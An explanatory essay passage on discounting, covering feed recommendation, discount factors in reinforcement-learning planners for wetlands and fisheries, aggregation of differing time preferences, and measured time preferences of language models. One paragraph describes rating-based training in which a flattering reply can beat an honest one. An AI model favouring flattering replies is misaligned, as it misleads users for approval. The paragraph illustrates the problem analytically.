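If clicks give too much weight to present pleasure, a platform might train its feed on regret instead, by asking people the next morning whether they wish they had stopped sooner. But their answers are biased too, because by then the pleasure is over and they are tired. Suppose a viewer gives last night's pleasure only 0.7 of its weight, just as she gave the next day's tiredness 0.7 of its weight the night before. If an episode gave her 5 units of pleasure and the tiredness takes away 4, watching it was a good choice, but in the morning she compares 3.5 with 4 and regrets it. A feed trained on her regrets would stop showing her things that she was right to watch.

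Kleinberg and colleagues also argue against minimising regret because the surest way to do it is to drive people off the platform. Even for those who stay, the least regretted feed may not be the best. In the example where moreish items were also more enjoyable, welfare peaked at about 25 with two unwanted items in an average session. Removing them would have lowered it to 20.

Ratings have a different problem, which is that they may not give enough weight to enrichment. Anwar and colleagues assume that people weigh enrichment more heavily when they rate something than when they choose it. This is plausible, since rating involves some reflection, but the increase may be too small. For example, an honest reply might have an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, and a flattering reply the reverse. If raters put a weight of 0.75 on enrichment and the rest on temptation, the honest reply wins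 by 6.5 to 3.5. If they put 0.4 on enrichment, well above the 0.25 typical of choices in the simulations, the flattering reply wins by 5.6 to 4.4.

Surveys are also scarce compared with clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them to diagnose a feed rather than train it. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming, and the platform should help people stop. If satisfaction keeps rising, engagement is a fairly safe target. This approach depends on the survey measuring welfare reasonably well, and it is harder to establish whether a few early answers can predict effects years later.

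Asking people in advance what they want avoids both the pull of the moment and the bad mood afterwards, since the pleasure and the downside are both still in the future. Whether a feed may hold people to their answer is a question about paternalism. The answer may also be wrong. A co-author of *Recommendation and Temptation* joined Netflix when it still mailed DVDs, first ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which lasts nearly four hours, and returned the disc unwatched four months later. Netflix could not have told from its records whether something more tempting came up every evening or the author never much wanted to watch a four-hour film after work and only liked the idea of it.

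## How a planning system's settings fix the weight

A planner that sets fishing quotas or runs a reservoir usually starts with a stated goal, whereas a feed has to infer what is good for its users from their clicks and answers. The planner's builders state the goal by writing a reward function that scores each step of its behaviour. They also decide how much weight later scores get, how long a step lasts and when the scoring stops. Changing any of these settings can reverse a recommendation, and builders often choose them for reasons unrelated to the future.

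### The discount factor in the objective

Reinforcement learning trains a planner by trial and error, usually in a simulator. At each step the program observes the state of the system, such as the size of a fish stock, and takes an action, such as setting a quota. The simulator then returns a reward and the next state. According to Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, the aim is to find the policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) with the highest expected value of

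R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … = Σ γ^t × R_t

Here R_t is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. If a step lasts a year, γ equals 1/(1 + the discount rate), so 0.98 means a rate of about 2.0% and 0.97 a rate of about 3.1%. The wetland's break-even rate is 2.6%, so a planner with γ at 0.98 would keep the wetland and one with γ at 0.97 would drain it.

A γ below 1 keeps the total finite. If no single reward exceeds 2 million, the total can't exceed 2/(1 − γ) million, which is 100 million when γ is 0.98. Without discounting, the wetland's total would be infinite.

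A γ below 1 also helps the calculation settle on an answer. A common method starts with a guess at the value of every state, then repeatedly replaces each guess with the immediate reward plus γ times the current guess for the next state. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) credits David Blackwell with proving in 1965 that each round of replacements multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Removing 99% of that error therefore takes at most 44 rounds when γ is 0.9, 459 when it is 0.99, and 4,603 when it is 0.999. There is no such guarantee when γ is 1.

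A planner can do without γ by maximising its average reward per step over an endless future. On that measure, keeping the wetland scores 2 million a year and draining it scores zero, because twenty years of crops add nothing to an infinite average. This is close to what Chichilnisky called a dictatorship of the future, since no temporary gain, however large, could justify draining. The average is also harder to compute. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) explains that average-reward methods have to estimate or assume whether the system can settle into separate long-run patterns. A wetland that can't recover once drained is such a system.

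### A preference or a tuning parameter

Economists treat the discount factor as a fact about what someone wants. Rawat contrasts this with reinforcement learning, where users often adjust it until training works. The formula is the same in both fields, so someone reading γ = 0.95 in a program can't tell whether anybody meant it as a judgement about the future.

Often nobody has deliberately chosen how much weight a planning system gives the future. *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023) tested several settings for programs that trace nerve pathways through brain scans and kept the ones that performed best. For most programs, this meant a discount factor (γ) between 0.5 and 0.85, compared with the usual 0.9 to 0.99. The paper suggests that low values may help because a program can collect extra reward by looping around instead of finishing its path, and a more short-sighted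 program has less reason to accept the temporary loss that looping involves. That is a sensible reason to choose 0.85 for tracing nerves, but in a wetland planner with yearly steps, the same value would mean a discount rate of nearly 18% a year.

*Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) reports that problems with a large γ are generally harder to solve, and that a small γ can help when data are scarce. But the best policy for a small γ can be very poor when judged by a long-term objective. A builder could train with whatever γ works, then compare the resulting policies using the γ the town would defend. That would at least show how much training with a smaller γ worsens long-term results.

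*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) offers another way to interpret γ, as the chance that the process survives each step. Stern justified his 0.1% in the same way. On this reading, a yearly γ of 0.95 for a wetland would imply a 5% chance every year that nothing afterwards matters, which is hard to believe.

Even a carefully chosen γ may not fit what people want. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that researchers adopted a fixed γ for practical reasons and never established that it suits human preferences in general. In his example, a walker on a cliff with three parallel paths can jump down a level but never climb back. Walking forever on the low path is worth 100, on the middle path 0 and on the high path 50. Pitis also assigns values to routes that switch paths, and proves that no fixed γ below 1 can reproduce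 all these values if the model has only one state per path. With γ at 0.9, rewards that fit the best routes rank two of the others in the wrong order.

Pitis then derives a more flexible rule from seven axioms about rational choice. The discount factor can vary with the state and the action, and can even exceed 1 for a while, as long as there is discounting in the long run. A planner that simply carries out its best plan may lose nothing by using a fixed discount factor, because Pitis shows that such a model can still give the best policy its correct value. But a council that rejects the best plan and asks about the runner-up could get a misleading answer.

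### The length of a step

γ applies once per step, so it means nothing until someone says how long a step is. At 0.99 a year, next year keeps 99% of its weight. At 0.99 a day, it keeps about 2.5%.

| Length of step | Weight on next year if γ = 0.99 | Equivalent yearly discount rate | γ needed for 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 99% | 1.0% | 0.971 |
| Month | 89% | 12.8% | 0.9975 |
| Week | 59% | 69% | 0.9994 |
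| Day | 2.5% | about 3,800% | 0.99992 |

Suppose the town's planner makes a decision once a year with γ at 0.99, and recommends keeping the wetland. An engineer switches it to monthly steps so that it can respond to floods, but doesn't change γ. The yearly discount rate rises from 1% to 12.8%. Draining the wetland is now worth 35.5 million and keeping it 15.6 million, so the planner recommends draining it, even though nobody decided to give the future less weight.

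The fix is to choose the yearly rate first and work out γ from it, but shorter steps then require more computation. At 3% a year, Blackwell's result guarantees that 99% of the error is gone after 156 rounds with yearly steps, but only after about 57,000 with daily ones. Builders of fast-acting systems are therefore tempted to settle for a lower γ. Some systems don't have a fixed time step. Pinterest's γ, for example, applies to events within a session, so it has no yearly equivalent.

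### Cut-offs and terminal values

A cut-off can determine the result whatever the discount rate. With a 20-year horizon, draining the wetland comes out ahead by 100 million to 40 million even at a rate of zero, so a council could not change the result by demanding a lower rate. It would need a horizon of more than 50 years.

Chess programmers faced this problem early. In 1950 Claude Shannon estimated that searching every possible game would require examining about 10^120 positions. Rawat recounts that Shannon proposed searching a limited number of moves ahead, then scoring the resulting position by features such as remaining pieces and king safety. Without that score, a program looking three moves ahead could win a pawn and then lose its queen on the fourth move.

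The score at the end of the search is a terminal value, like the value the town could put on handing the wetland on intact. For a plan that covers H steps, the planner maximises

R₀ + γR₁ + … + γ^(H−1)R_(H−1) + γ^H × V

where V is the estimated value of whatever state the plan leaves behind. Take the wetland at a 2% discount rate with a 20-year horizon. Draining is worth 81.8 million, and the first 20 years of keeping the wetland are worth 32.7 million. An intact wetland will be worth 100 million in year 20, or 67.3 million today, which brings the total for keeping it to 100 million. The planner now reaches the same result as one with an endless horizon.

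The difficulty is getting V right. In this example, the planner will drain the wetland if it underestimates V by a little over a quarter, putting it below 73 million. Many recent systems learn V instead of asking a person for it. TD-MPC2, one of the systems in Rawat's survey, plans a short sequence of actions, adds a learned estimate of what follows, carries out the first action and then plans again. But it learns that estimate with the same γ, so the terminal value can account for rewards beyond a short horizon without changing how heavily the planner discounts them.

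### How many fish to leave

A fishery shows the effect of γ more sharply than the wetland does, because the planner chooses how much to leave as well as whether to leave anything. Suppose a stock of S tonnes grows each year by

r × S × (1 − S/K)

Here r is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and K is the largest stock the water can support. In this formula and the ones below, δ is the planner's whole discount rate, as is usual in fishery economics, not just pure time preference. The formula is for a fishery where catching fish costs nothing and the price never changes.

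An extra tonne left in the water becomes 1 + r(1 − 2S/K) tonnes by next year. A tonne sold today is worth as much as 1 + δ tonnes sold next year. The planner should leave more fish as long as the first number is larger, and stop when the two are equal. Solving r(1 − 2S/K) = δ gives the best stock to leave:

S = (K/2) × (1 − δ/r)

For a species that grows at 5% a year in water that can support 100,000 tonnes, the result is as follows.

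| Discount rate δ | γ with yearly steps | Stock left (tonnes) | Lasting yearly catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50,000 | 1,250 |
| 1% | 0.990 | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| 3% | 0.971 | 20,000 | 800 |
| 5% | 0.952 | 0 | 0 |

At a 5% discount rate, the planner catches every fish, because selling 50,000 tonnes and investing the money at 5% earns the value of 2,500 tonnes a year, twice the largest catch the stock could sustain. *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (Clark, 1973) uses this logic to show that extinction can result from careful profit-seeking as well as from carelessness. A γ between 0.9 and 0.95 is common in reinforcement learning, and with yearly steps a planner using any value in that range would wipe out this species. A fish that grows at 50% a year is much safer, since raising the discount rate from 1% to 5% lowers its best stock only from 0.49K to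 0.45K.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that fishing costs nothing. Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction. Comment on Smith*, argues that an earlier case for optimal extinction relied on special assumptions about harvesting, and that under a more standard assumption even a very slow-growing species should survive. If the last fish are hard to find, catching them may cost more than they sell for. A rising price is also a reason to leave more fish. If the value of the fish grows by 1.5% a year, the planner should compare the stock's growth with roughly 3.5% instead of 5%, and would leave 15,000 tonnes.

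Whether extinction is optimal also depends on the size of the stock. *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, by Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser, lets the benefit per tonne vary with the size of the harvest, and finds that a discount rate above the species' growth rate makes extinction optimal only when the stock is already small. Cropper's *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* shows that if a species needs some minimum number to survive, fishing out a small enough stock can be the most profitable choice at any discount rate. So a γ close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a planner will protect a species whose stock is small. To guarantee that, the town has to limit the harvest or put a value on the living fish.

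### The last year of a 33-year plan

Ermon, Conrad and colleagues (2012), in *Playing games against nature*, encountered the cut-off problem when planning Pacific halibut harvests. They fitted a model to data from 1975 to 2007 for one of the fishery's main regulatory areas. They then calculated the harvests that would earn the most over 33 years at a 5% discount rate, assuming that natural conditions would turn out as badly as the data allowed. The program worked backwards from the last year, a method called dynamic programming, rather than learning by trial and error. The results come from the model, not from a real fishery.

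The best plan closed the fishery periodically. In the first year, for instance, boats would fish only if the stock was above about 177 million pounds, and would then reduce it to 133 million. In the last year, however, the plan called for a very large harvest, because fish left in the water after year 33 did not count toward the objective. Some halibut would remain only because, on the study's cost figures, fishing becomes unprofitable when the stock falls to about 70 million pounds, around 14% of what the area could support.

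Ermon and colleagues call this harvest an artefact of the finite horizon and note that it brings in less than 8% of total discounted revenue. That is a fair defence of their revenue comparison, but it is less reassuring about the fish, because at a 5% discount rate money earned in year 33 keeps only a fifth of its weight, and a huge harvest can add little to the total.

They also tested a planner that looked 33 years ahead every year and carried out only the first year of each plan, so it never reached the final year's harvest. Discounted revenue was $874 million, compared with $905 million for the original plan and $707 million for the harvest rates that managers had actually used. Endless postponement protected the stock here, but it was a fault in the forestry planner that never felled its timber, which had the same sliding window. This suggests that builders shouldn't rely on a sliding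 window to replace a terminal value.

### Harvest policies that programs learned

Lapeyrolerie and colleagues tested whether a program could learn a good harvest policy without information about how the fish reproduce. They trained it in a simulated fishery simple enough for them to calculate the best policy separately. That policy is to catch nothing when the stock is below a target size and only the surplus when it is above. Over 100 simulated runs, the program earned almost exactly as much as the best policy and left slightly more fish.

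Those extra fish reflect a lack of practice rather than caution. The program's quotas were furthest below the best ones at large stock sizes, which the simulations rarely reached. Matching the best policy shows only that the program learned its objective well, because "best" already includes whatever discounting the objective contains. With a low enough γ, a program that learned equally well would fish a slow-growing stock to nothing.

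The researchers then worked out what quotas the trained program would have set for Argentine hake between 1986 and 2014, when the stock fell sharply. Its quotas were lower than the real harvests in every year, and it would eventually have closed the fishery. Nobody applied these quotas, so Lapeyrolerie and colleagues say they can't know whether the hake would have recovered.

Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Inform Harvest Control Rule Design*, used a more realistic simulator, based on walleye in the lakes of Alberta. Walleye occasionally have a year with at least ten times the usual number of young, and each simulation ran for 1,000 years to include about 25 of these. The researchers scored every policy by its total over the whole period, without discounting. (Training software often has a γ of its own, so an undiscounted score doesn't prove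 that a program learned without discounting.)

When the goal was the total catch, the learned policies did no better than a simple rule with well-chosen numbers. When only large "trophy" fish counted, a policy given the average weight of the fish scored about 30% more than any other. It limited fishing after a year that produced many young fish, then fished heavily about 8 to 15 years later, when they had grown. Both cases used the same lake and no discounting, so the change in reward function alone made waiting worthwhile. With a yearly γ of 0.9, a catch ten years away would keep only 35% of its weight, and the case for waiting would be much weaker.

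The longest wait comes from another simulation by Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, in which an ecosystem slowly deteriorates towards a collapse that is hard to reverse. They compared a learned policy with a rule that spends just enough each year to stop conditions getting worse. Under that rule, the ecosystem stayed close to collapse, and random shocks eventually caused one in most runs. The learned policy spent much more at first to move the ecosystem further from collapse. When the ecosystem collapsed anyway, the policy usually restored it, giving up in only 3 of 100 runs.

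The early spending took about 200 yearly steps to pay off. HM Treasury's 125-year limit would probably have excluded the payoff. Without a cut-off, a reward 200 years away keeps 13% of its weight if γ is 0.99, but only 0.0035% if γ is 0.95. A planner with the lower value would have almost no reason to make that investment.

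## Combining people and goals with different time preferences

The planners in the previous section each had a single discount factor, γ, but a planner often has to serve several people with different discount factors, or one person whose goals have different ones. If the planner works out what each plan is worth at each γ and adds up the results, it can choose a plan that looks best every day but never gets carried out.

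### Always starting tomorrow

*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example of an agent with two goals, play and work, that chooses one each day. A day of play gives a reward of 0.5 and has a discount factor (γ) of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about playing later than about playing now. A day of work gives a reward of 0.3 and has a γ of 0.9, because the benefits of work come late anyway, so a day's delay hardly matters.

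| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. From today's point of view, tomorrow's play is worth only 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, so the agent plans to work tomorrow. But the next day, the agent again compares 0.5 with 0.3 and plays. It does the same every day and ends up with the worst plan in the table, even though each goal has a constant discount rate.

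Official appraisals can have the same fault. Suppose the town can run a vaccination campaign once, in any year, at a cost of 1 million and with health benefits worth 1.2 million. HM Treasury has discounted health at 1.5% and money at 3.5%, so waiting shrinks the cost faster than the benefit. At those rates the best plan is to vaccinate in 34 years, which is worth 413,000 today, while vaccinating now is worth 200,000. If the town repeats the calculation every year with the same figures, the best date will always be 34 years away.

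Two people who decide together can also reverse their plans, even if neither would do so alone. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, imagine a household in which Constantine has a γ of 0.5 and Patience a γ of 0.8. Each of them can have 10 units of welfare today or 15 tomorrow. Adding their values gives 20 for today and 19.5 for tomorrow, so they take the 10. If both options are a day further off, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait for the 15. Constantine alone would take the 10 in both cases, and Patience alone would wait.

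This happens because Constantine's influence shrinks the further away the welfare is. Welfare ten days away has a weight of 0.107 for Patience and 0.001 for him, so she decides almost alone. The household's combined weight falls by 35% over the first day, 31.5% over the second and eventually about 20% a day, which is Patience's rate. Jackson and Yariv prove that adding up the values of people who differ only in their discount factors always produces a present bias. If those factors were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the total would follow the hyperbola 1/(1 + t) exactly. Weitzman's effective rate falls over time for the same arithmetical reason, although his planner was unsure about a single rate rather than serving people with different rates.

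In Jackson and Yariv's laboratory experiments, three-quarters of the people choosing for a group showed a present bias, and under 2% were consistent. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that the participants never revisited a decision. The experiments therefore show that people discount unevenly on a group's behalf, but don't show that they would abandon a plan.

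### Why no single discount factor fits

Pitis proves that the difficulty is general. When discount factors differ, no combined ranking of plans can meet all of these conditions:

1. It ranks uncertain plans by their expected value.
2. It is consistent over time, so it ranks tomorrow's options today in the order it will rank them tomorrow.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two plans, so is the combined ranking.

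(It also has to give everybody some influence, and to work whatever their preferences are.)

The economist John Harsanyi had shown that the only way to combine people's values that meets the first and third conditions is to multiply each person's value by a fixed weight and add the results. Suppose two plans are the same today and differ from tomorrow onwards. Constantine is indifferent between them, but tomorrow Patience will value one of them 1 unit more than the other. If her weight is w, the household will value that plan w more tomorrow. Today she values the difference at 0.8, so the household values it at 0.8w, and the household's own discount factor must therefore be 0.8. But there are also plans that Patience finds equally good and Constantine doesn't, and for these the same reasoning requires a household factor of 0.5.

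The proof allows the discount factor to vary with the situation and the action, so its result also applies to the flexible rule that Pitis derived in 2019.

A builder might try averaging the discount factors instead. This table uses an example from Jackson and Yariv with numbers filled in.

| Option | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Value at γ = 0 | Value at γ = 0.5 | Value at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
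| Steady | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 17.5 | 30 |
| Late | 11 | 4 | 16 | 11 | 17 | 31 |
| Early | 12 | 4 | 13 | 12 | 17.25 | 29 |

Suppose the planner serves one person with a γ of 0 and another with a γ of 1. Both prefer Late to Steady, but a planner that uses their average γ of 0.5 chooses Steady. Jackson and Yariv prove that a collective ranking with a constant discount rate respects unanimous preferences only if it uses one member's discount factor. If nobody else shares that factor, that member's preferences alone determine the ranking.

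Voting doesn't help either. If a third person with a γ of 0.5 joins the other two, one majority prefers Early to Late, another prefers Late to Steady, and a third majority prefers Steady to Early.

In Jackson and Yariv's model, everyone shares one stream of benefits. The economist Stéphane Zuber finds in *The aggregation of preferences* (2011) that a ranking that respects unanimous preferences can ignore the past and still be consistent only under conditions that real preferences are unlikely to meet. For the ranking to discount at a constant rate as well, everyone must already have the same rate.

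### A reward that remembers

Pitis concludes that the agent has to take the past into account. After each step, it multiplies the weight on each goal by that goal's own γ. Play and work both start with a weight of 1. After one day the weights are 0.5 and 0.9, so play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the agent works. It gave the second day's options these same values on the first day, so it keeps to its plan.

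This program needs little computation because it stores only one extra number for each goal. If it stored its whole history of playing or working, it would have to distinguish over a billion possible histories after 30 days.

More seriously, the first day's preferences govern every later day, so an agent that came to want an occasional day off would never get one. The weight on play falls by 44% a day relative to the weight on work, and after ten days this ratio is 0.3% of its starting value.

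Millner and Heal reach the same formula for groups of people and explain when it is fair. They point out that Jackson and Yariv define consistency too strictly, by assuming that a group must rank the same future the same way whatever the date, and they drop that assumption while keeping consistency.

In an example from Millner and Heal, the twins Ada and Bertha inherit a fortune at 60, and a planner divides it equally. Ada spends her half quickly and Bertha saves. A planner who used the same weights ten years later would see that Ada had less, and would take some of Bertha's savings to make them equal again. If the weights shift towards Bertha over time, the planner lets her keep her savings. Millner and Heal show that shifting the weights is equivalent to giving each twin's total welfare since the inheritance a fixed weight. Ada gets less weight at 70 because she has already used more of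 her share.

That defence doesn't carry over to later generations. Suppose half the town discounts at 1% a year and the other half at 5%. After 50 years, the impatient half would have only 14% as much weight as the patient half. Many of the impatient residents by then would have been born after the start, so they would have had no early benefits to make up for their smaller influence.

For decisions across generations, Millner and Heal describe a ranking that adds up everyone's lifetime welfare and ignores living people's opinions about what later generations deserve. The ranking is consistent, but they doubt that a real country would ignore its citizens' opinions when deciding how fast to extract its oil. They think each generation is more likely to reach its own compromise between those opinions and so revise its predecessors' plans.

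### Giving later generations a say

In earlier results, the planner had to follow any preference shared by everyone now alive. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto*, require this only when everyone in every generation shares the preference. The planner can then discount at a constant rate without ignoring anybody.

If people have different tastes and the horizon is long enough, the planner generally has to be more patient than the most patient of them. Suppose the most patient person, Patience, gives next year's welfare a weight of 0.8. The people alive next year give it full weight, so a planner who also counts their preferences will go above 0.8. A planner who gives it a weight (γ) of 0.9 could get 0.8 from Patience's preferences and 0.1 from the next generation's. A planner with a γ of 0.7 would have to give the next generation's preferences a negative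 weight.

If the town's most patient resident discounted welfare at 1% a year, the council would have to use less than 1%. If incomes didn't grow, it would keep the wetland. However, a single unusually patient resident could set the limit for everyone. The planner may also overrule a preference that every living person shares, which an elected council might find hard to defend.

Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting, in which the first day's preferences gradually lose their hold. After each step,

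new weight = m × (old weight × γ of the goal / γ of the planner) + (1 − m) × fresh weight

The fresh weight reflects what people want now, and m sets how much of the past the planner keeps, from none at 0, where it starts again every day, to all of it at 1. (Pitis writes η for m, but η already has another meaning in the Ramsey rule.)

Pitis tests this on an agent whose tastes change over ten days, from wanting to play every day to valuing play only once every ten days.

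| m | What the agent does | Value to the first day's decision-maker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | plays once, works for 50 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.198 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At 0.98, the first decision-maker loses less than 0.1% of the best possible value because they hardly care about day 50. Later decision-makers eventually get what they want, but they wait 50 days for their day off, and the table doesn't measure how much they lose by waiting.

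A fading memory is also easier for software to handle. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, study a related problem in which a program allocates resources and tracks what each person has received. If all past benefits count in full, the totals keep growing, and their learning program failed as the horizon lengthened. When older benefits counted for less, the totals stayed bounded and the program learned fair policies.

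The formula still needs a γ for the planner, and Pitis leaves its value open as an ethical question. With a perfect memory, the choice doesn't affect what the agent does, because it scales all the weights equally, but it can matter a great deal when memory fades. In the original play-and-work example with m at 0.65, the agent eventually settles on work if the planner's γ is 0.9, but plays forever if it is 1.

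Historical discounting does little to protect the wetland. The first planner has full control at the start, and if that planner drains the wetland, later residents can't restore it however much weight they get. The method protects later people only when choices are still open to them.

### Agreeing on one rate

If everyone had the same discount factor, a planner could add up their values and stay consistent. Pitis therefore suggests that an "objective" time preference, if one exists, would resolve the impossibility, though the planner would have to use it in place of the preferences people express.

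This often works for goals, because what looks like a difference in discount rates may be a difference in how values change over time. Under Freeman and Groom's approach to health, with a single rate of 3.5%, the benefit of the town's vaccination campaign would grow by about 2% a year, from 1.2 million to about 2.4 million by year 34. The town would then no longer gain by waiting and would carry out its plan, though waiting 34 years to vaccinate anyone may still be a bad plan. The weight on health rises relative to the weight on money just as it would under Pitis's rule, but here the reason is rising incomes.

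Using one discount rate for different people is harder to justify. Feng and Ke cite a result by Millner that people who disagree about discounting will agree on the long-run social rate, provided they aren't fully paternalistic. This may help with decisions about the distant future, but it doesn't determine what a household should do this week.

Many systems can avoid the question because they don't need a combined ranking. A feed can rank videos separately for Constantine and Patience, just as the twins' planner can divide the money and let each spend her half as she likes. The town can't divide the wetland this way, because if it is drained, it is drained for everyone. If the argument from impartiality is right, the council should use a shared δ of zero between generations, whatever rates its residents prefer.

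## What time preferences do language models show?

A planner's builders can tell a council what discount factor they used, but a chat assistant usually has no explicit one. Researchers instead infer from its choices how much weight it gives to later effects, as psychologists do with people.

### Measuring patience with money

The usual method is to offer a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. In the hyperbolic formula V = A/(1 + kD), $60 today and $100 in 100 days are worth the same when k is about 0.0067 per day. Anyone who takes the $60 has a higher k, and anyone who waits has a lower one. Repeating the question with other sums and delays narrows down k.

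The psychologist Kris Kirby and colleagues published a well-known set of 27 such questions in 1999, with delays ranging from a week to about six months. They scored each person by finding the k that fit the most of that person's answers.

A person may take the $60 because the rent is due, but a language model has nothing to spend money on. Its k summarizes how it answers questions about money, and showing that its advice follows the same pattern requires further evidence.

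### Results from 2024 and 2025

In *LLM economicus?*, Ross, Kim and Lo (2024) tested nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They offered a choice between a smaller sum immediately and $1,000 after a delay, which ranged from one month to 50 years. Because a model's answers vary, they asked each question 100 times and looked for the immediate sum at which the model chose to wait half the time. Only three models, among them GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, passed a preliminary check that they preferred some money to none and valued money less the later it came. All three discounted more steeply than people did in the earlier human experiments.

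In early 2025, Mazeika and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that a hyperbolic discount curve fit the choices of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. If the model's advice followed the same curve, that advice could reverse as a payment drew near.

Later that year, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, tested how far an instruction could change such choices. They gave twelve models a list of eight choices, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model where in the list it would first choose to wait. An instruction to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" preceded the list. The answers implied discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the factors under the two instructions could differ by at most 0.33.

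Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini came close to that. GPT-4o moved slightly in the wrong direction, discounting more when told to be future-oriented. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma 3 gave identical answers whatever the instruction, while GPT-4o and the smaller Llama model gave scattered answers. DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 Mini also became more patient when told to act as a finance minister and less patient when told to imagine a national disaster. None of the twelve models responded to being told it was a person living in Iran, the United States or Europe.

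Mazyaki and colleagues link those two models' responsiveness to their training in step-by-step reasoning. That is possible, but two models are a small sample to generalise from. The stakes were also tiny, and the scale has little room to register patience. In the example above, someone only just willing to wait has a discount factor of 0.95 over four weeks, which compounds to 0.51 over a year. If 0.95 is the highest score, the test can't distinguish a model that discounts money by about half each year from one that uses the British government's 3% rate.

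### A lower k than people have

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, gave Kirby's questionnaire to several newer models. Their results, published in June, point the opposite way from the 2024 results. The last column of the table shows the share of its value that money keeps when it is a year away, calculated with the hyperbolic formula.

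| Who answered | k per day | Value left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | 63% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 52% |
| People without a drug addiction | 0.013 | 17% |
| People in treatment for heroin addiction | 0.025 | 10% |

(The Qwen models come from the Chinese company Alibaba, and "4B" means 4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Three systems probably share a score because the method can return only a couple of dozen different values.)

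These models were much more patient than the people Kirby tested, but far less patient than a finance ministry that uses a discount rate of 3%. At that rate, money a year away keeps 97% of its value. Because k is a daily figure, a k of just 0.0016 amounts to a discount rate of 58% over the first year.

It is hard to say whether models have become more patient since 2024. Ross and colleagues used older models, a larger sum and delays of up to 50 years, and compared the answers with a different group of people. The larger sum matters because people tend to discount large sums less steeply than small ones. A fair comparison would require asking both generations of models the same questions.

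### From months to generations

Even the one-year figures go beyond the evidence, because the longest delay in Kirby's questionnaire is about six months. Applying the fitted curve to the town's wetland would go much further beyond it. With k at 0.0016 per day, a benefit 50 years away keeps 3% of its value, compared with 23% at a constant 3% a year. But the hyperbolic curve flattens, so from about year 152 it gives benefits more weight than the constant rate does. Under this curve, the town would drain the wetland if the calculation covered any period up to 690 years, and keep it if the calculation covered more than about 700. This result comes from extending a curve fitted to a few months across several centuries, and should not be read as a model's opinion about wetlands.

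A second experiment by Rios-Sialer and colleagues shows the problem over only ten years. They offered a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. With Qwen3-4B's k of 0.0025, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 today and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the model should take the $20,000. But when the question gave no deadline, it chose the $100,000 about 97% of the time.

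The score may be unreliable even within the questionnaire. Rios-Sialer and colleagues kept the immediate sum and the delay in each of the 27 questions but varied the later sum, up to 20 times the immediate one, to find where the model's choice changed. Qwen3-4B's choice changed in 26 questions, with a median k of 0.018, seven times its score on the ordinary questionnaire. By this measure, the model is more impatient than the human comparison group.

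Qwen3-4B did worse when asked to reason first. It chose $31 today over $85 in a week, citing inflation, and still chose the $31 when the later sum reached $620. When it reasoned first, the researchers found a switching point, the later sum at which the model chooses to wait, in only 10 questions. The larger Qwen3-8B sometimes made the opposite mistake. When told to act as someone in treatment for heroin addiction, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take the same amount immediately, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

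Both models answered as an assigned persona throughout, since even the ordinary instructions described a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. Their scores may reflect what they associate with such a person as much as any preference that would affect their advice to other people.

### Choosing a payment that misses the deadline

The experiment with $20,000 mainly tested whether models could take account of a deadline. The later payment was $100,000, $300,000 or $500,000, and most versions of the question stated a time horizon. If that horizon is two years, only the $20,000 arrives in time, however patient the model is. Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the wording, the labels and the order of the options, which made 960 questions for each of 30 models. The table shows how often four of the models chose the ten-year payment.

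| Time horizon | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Qwen3-4B | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 47% | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 years | 50% | 82% | 0% | 1% |
| 5 years | 53% | 92% | 0% | 3% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 years | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82% |
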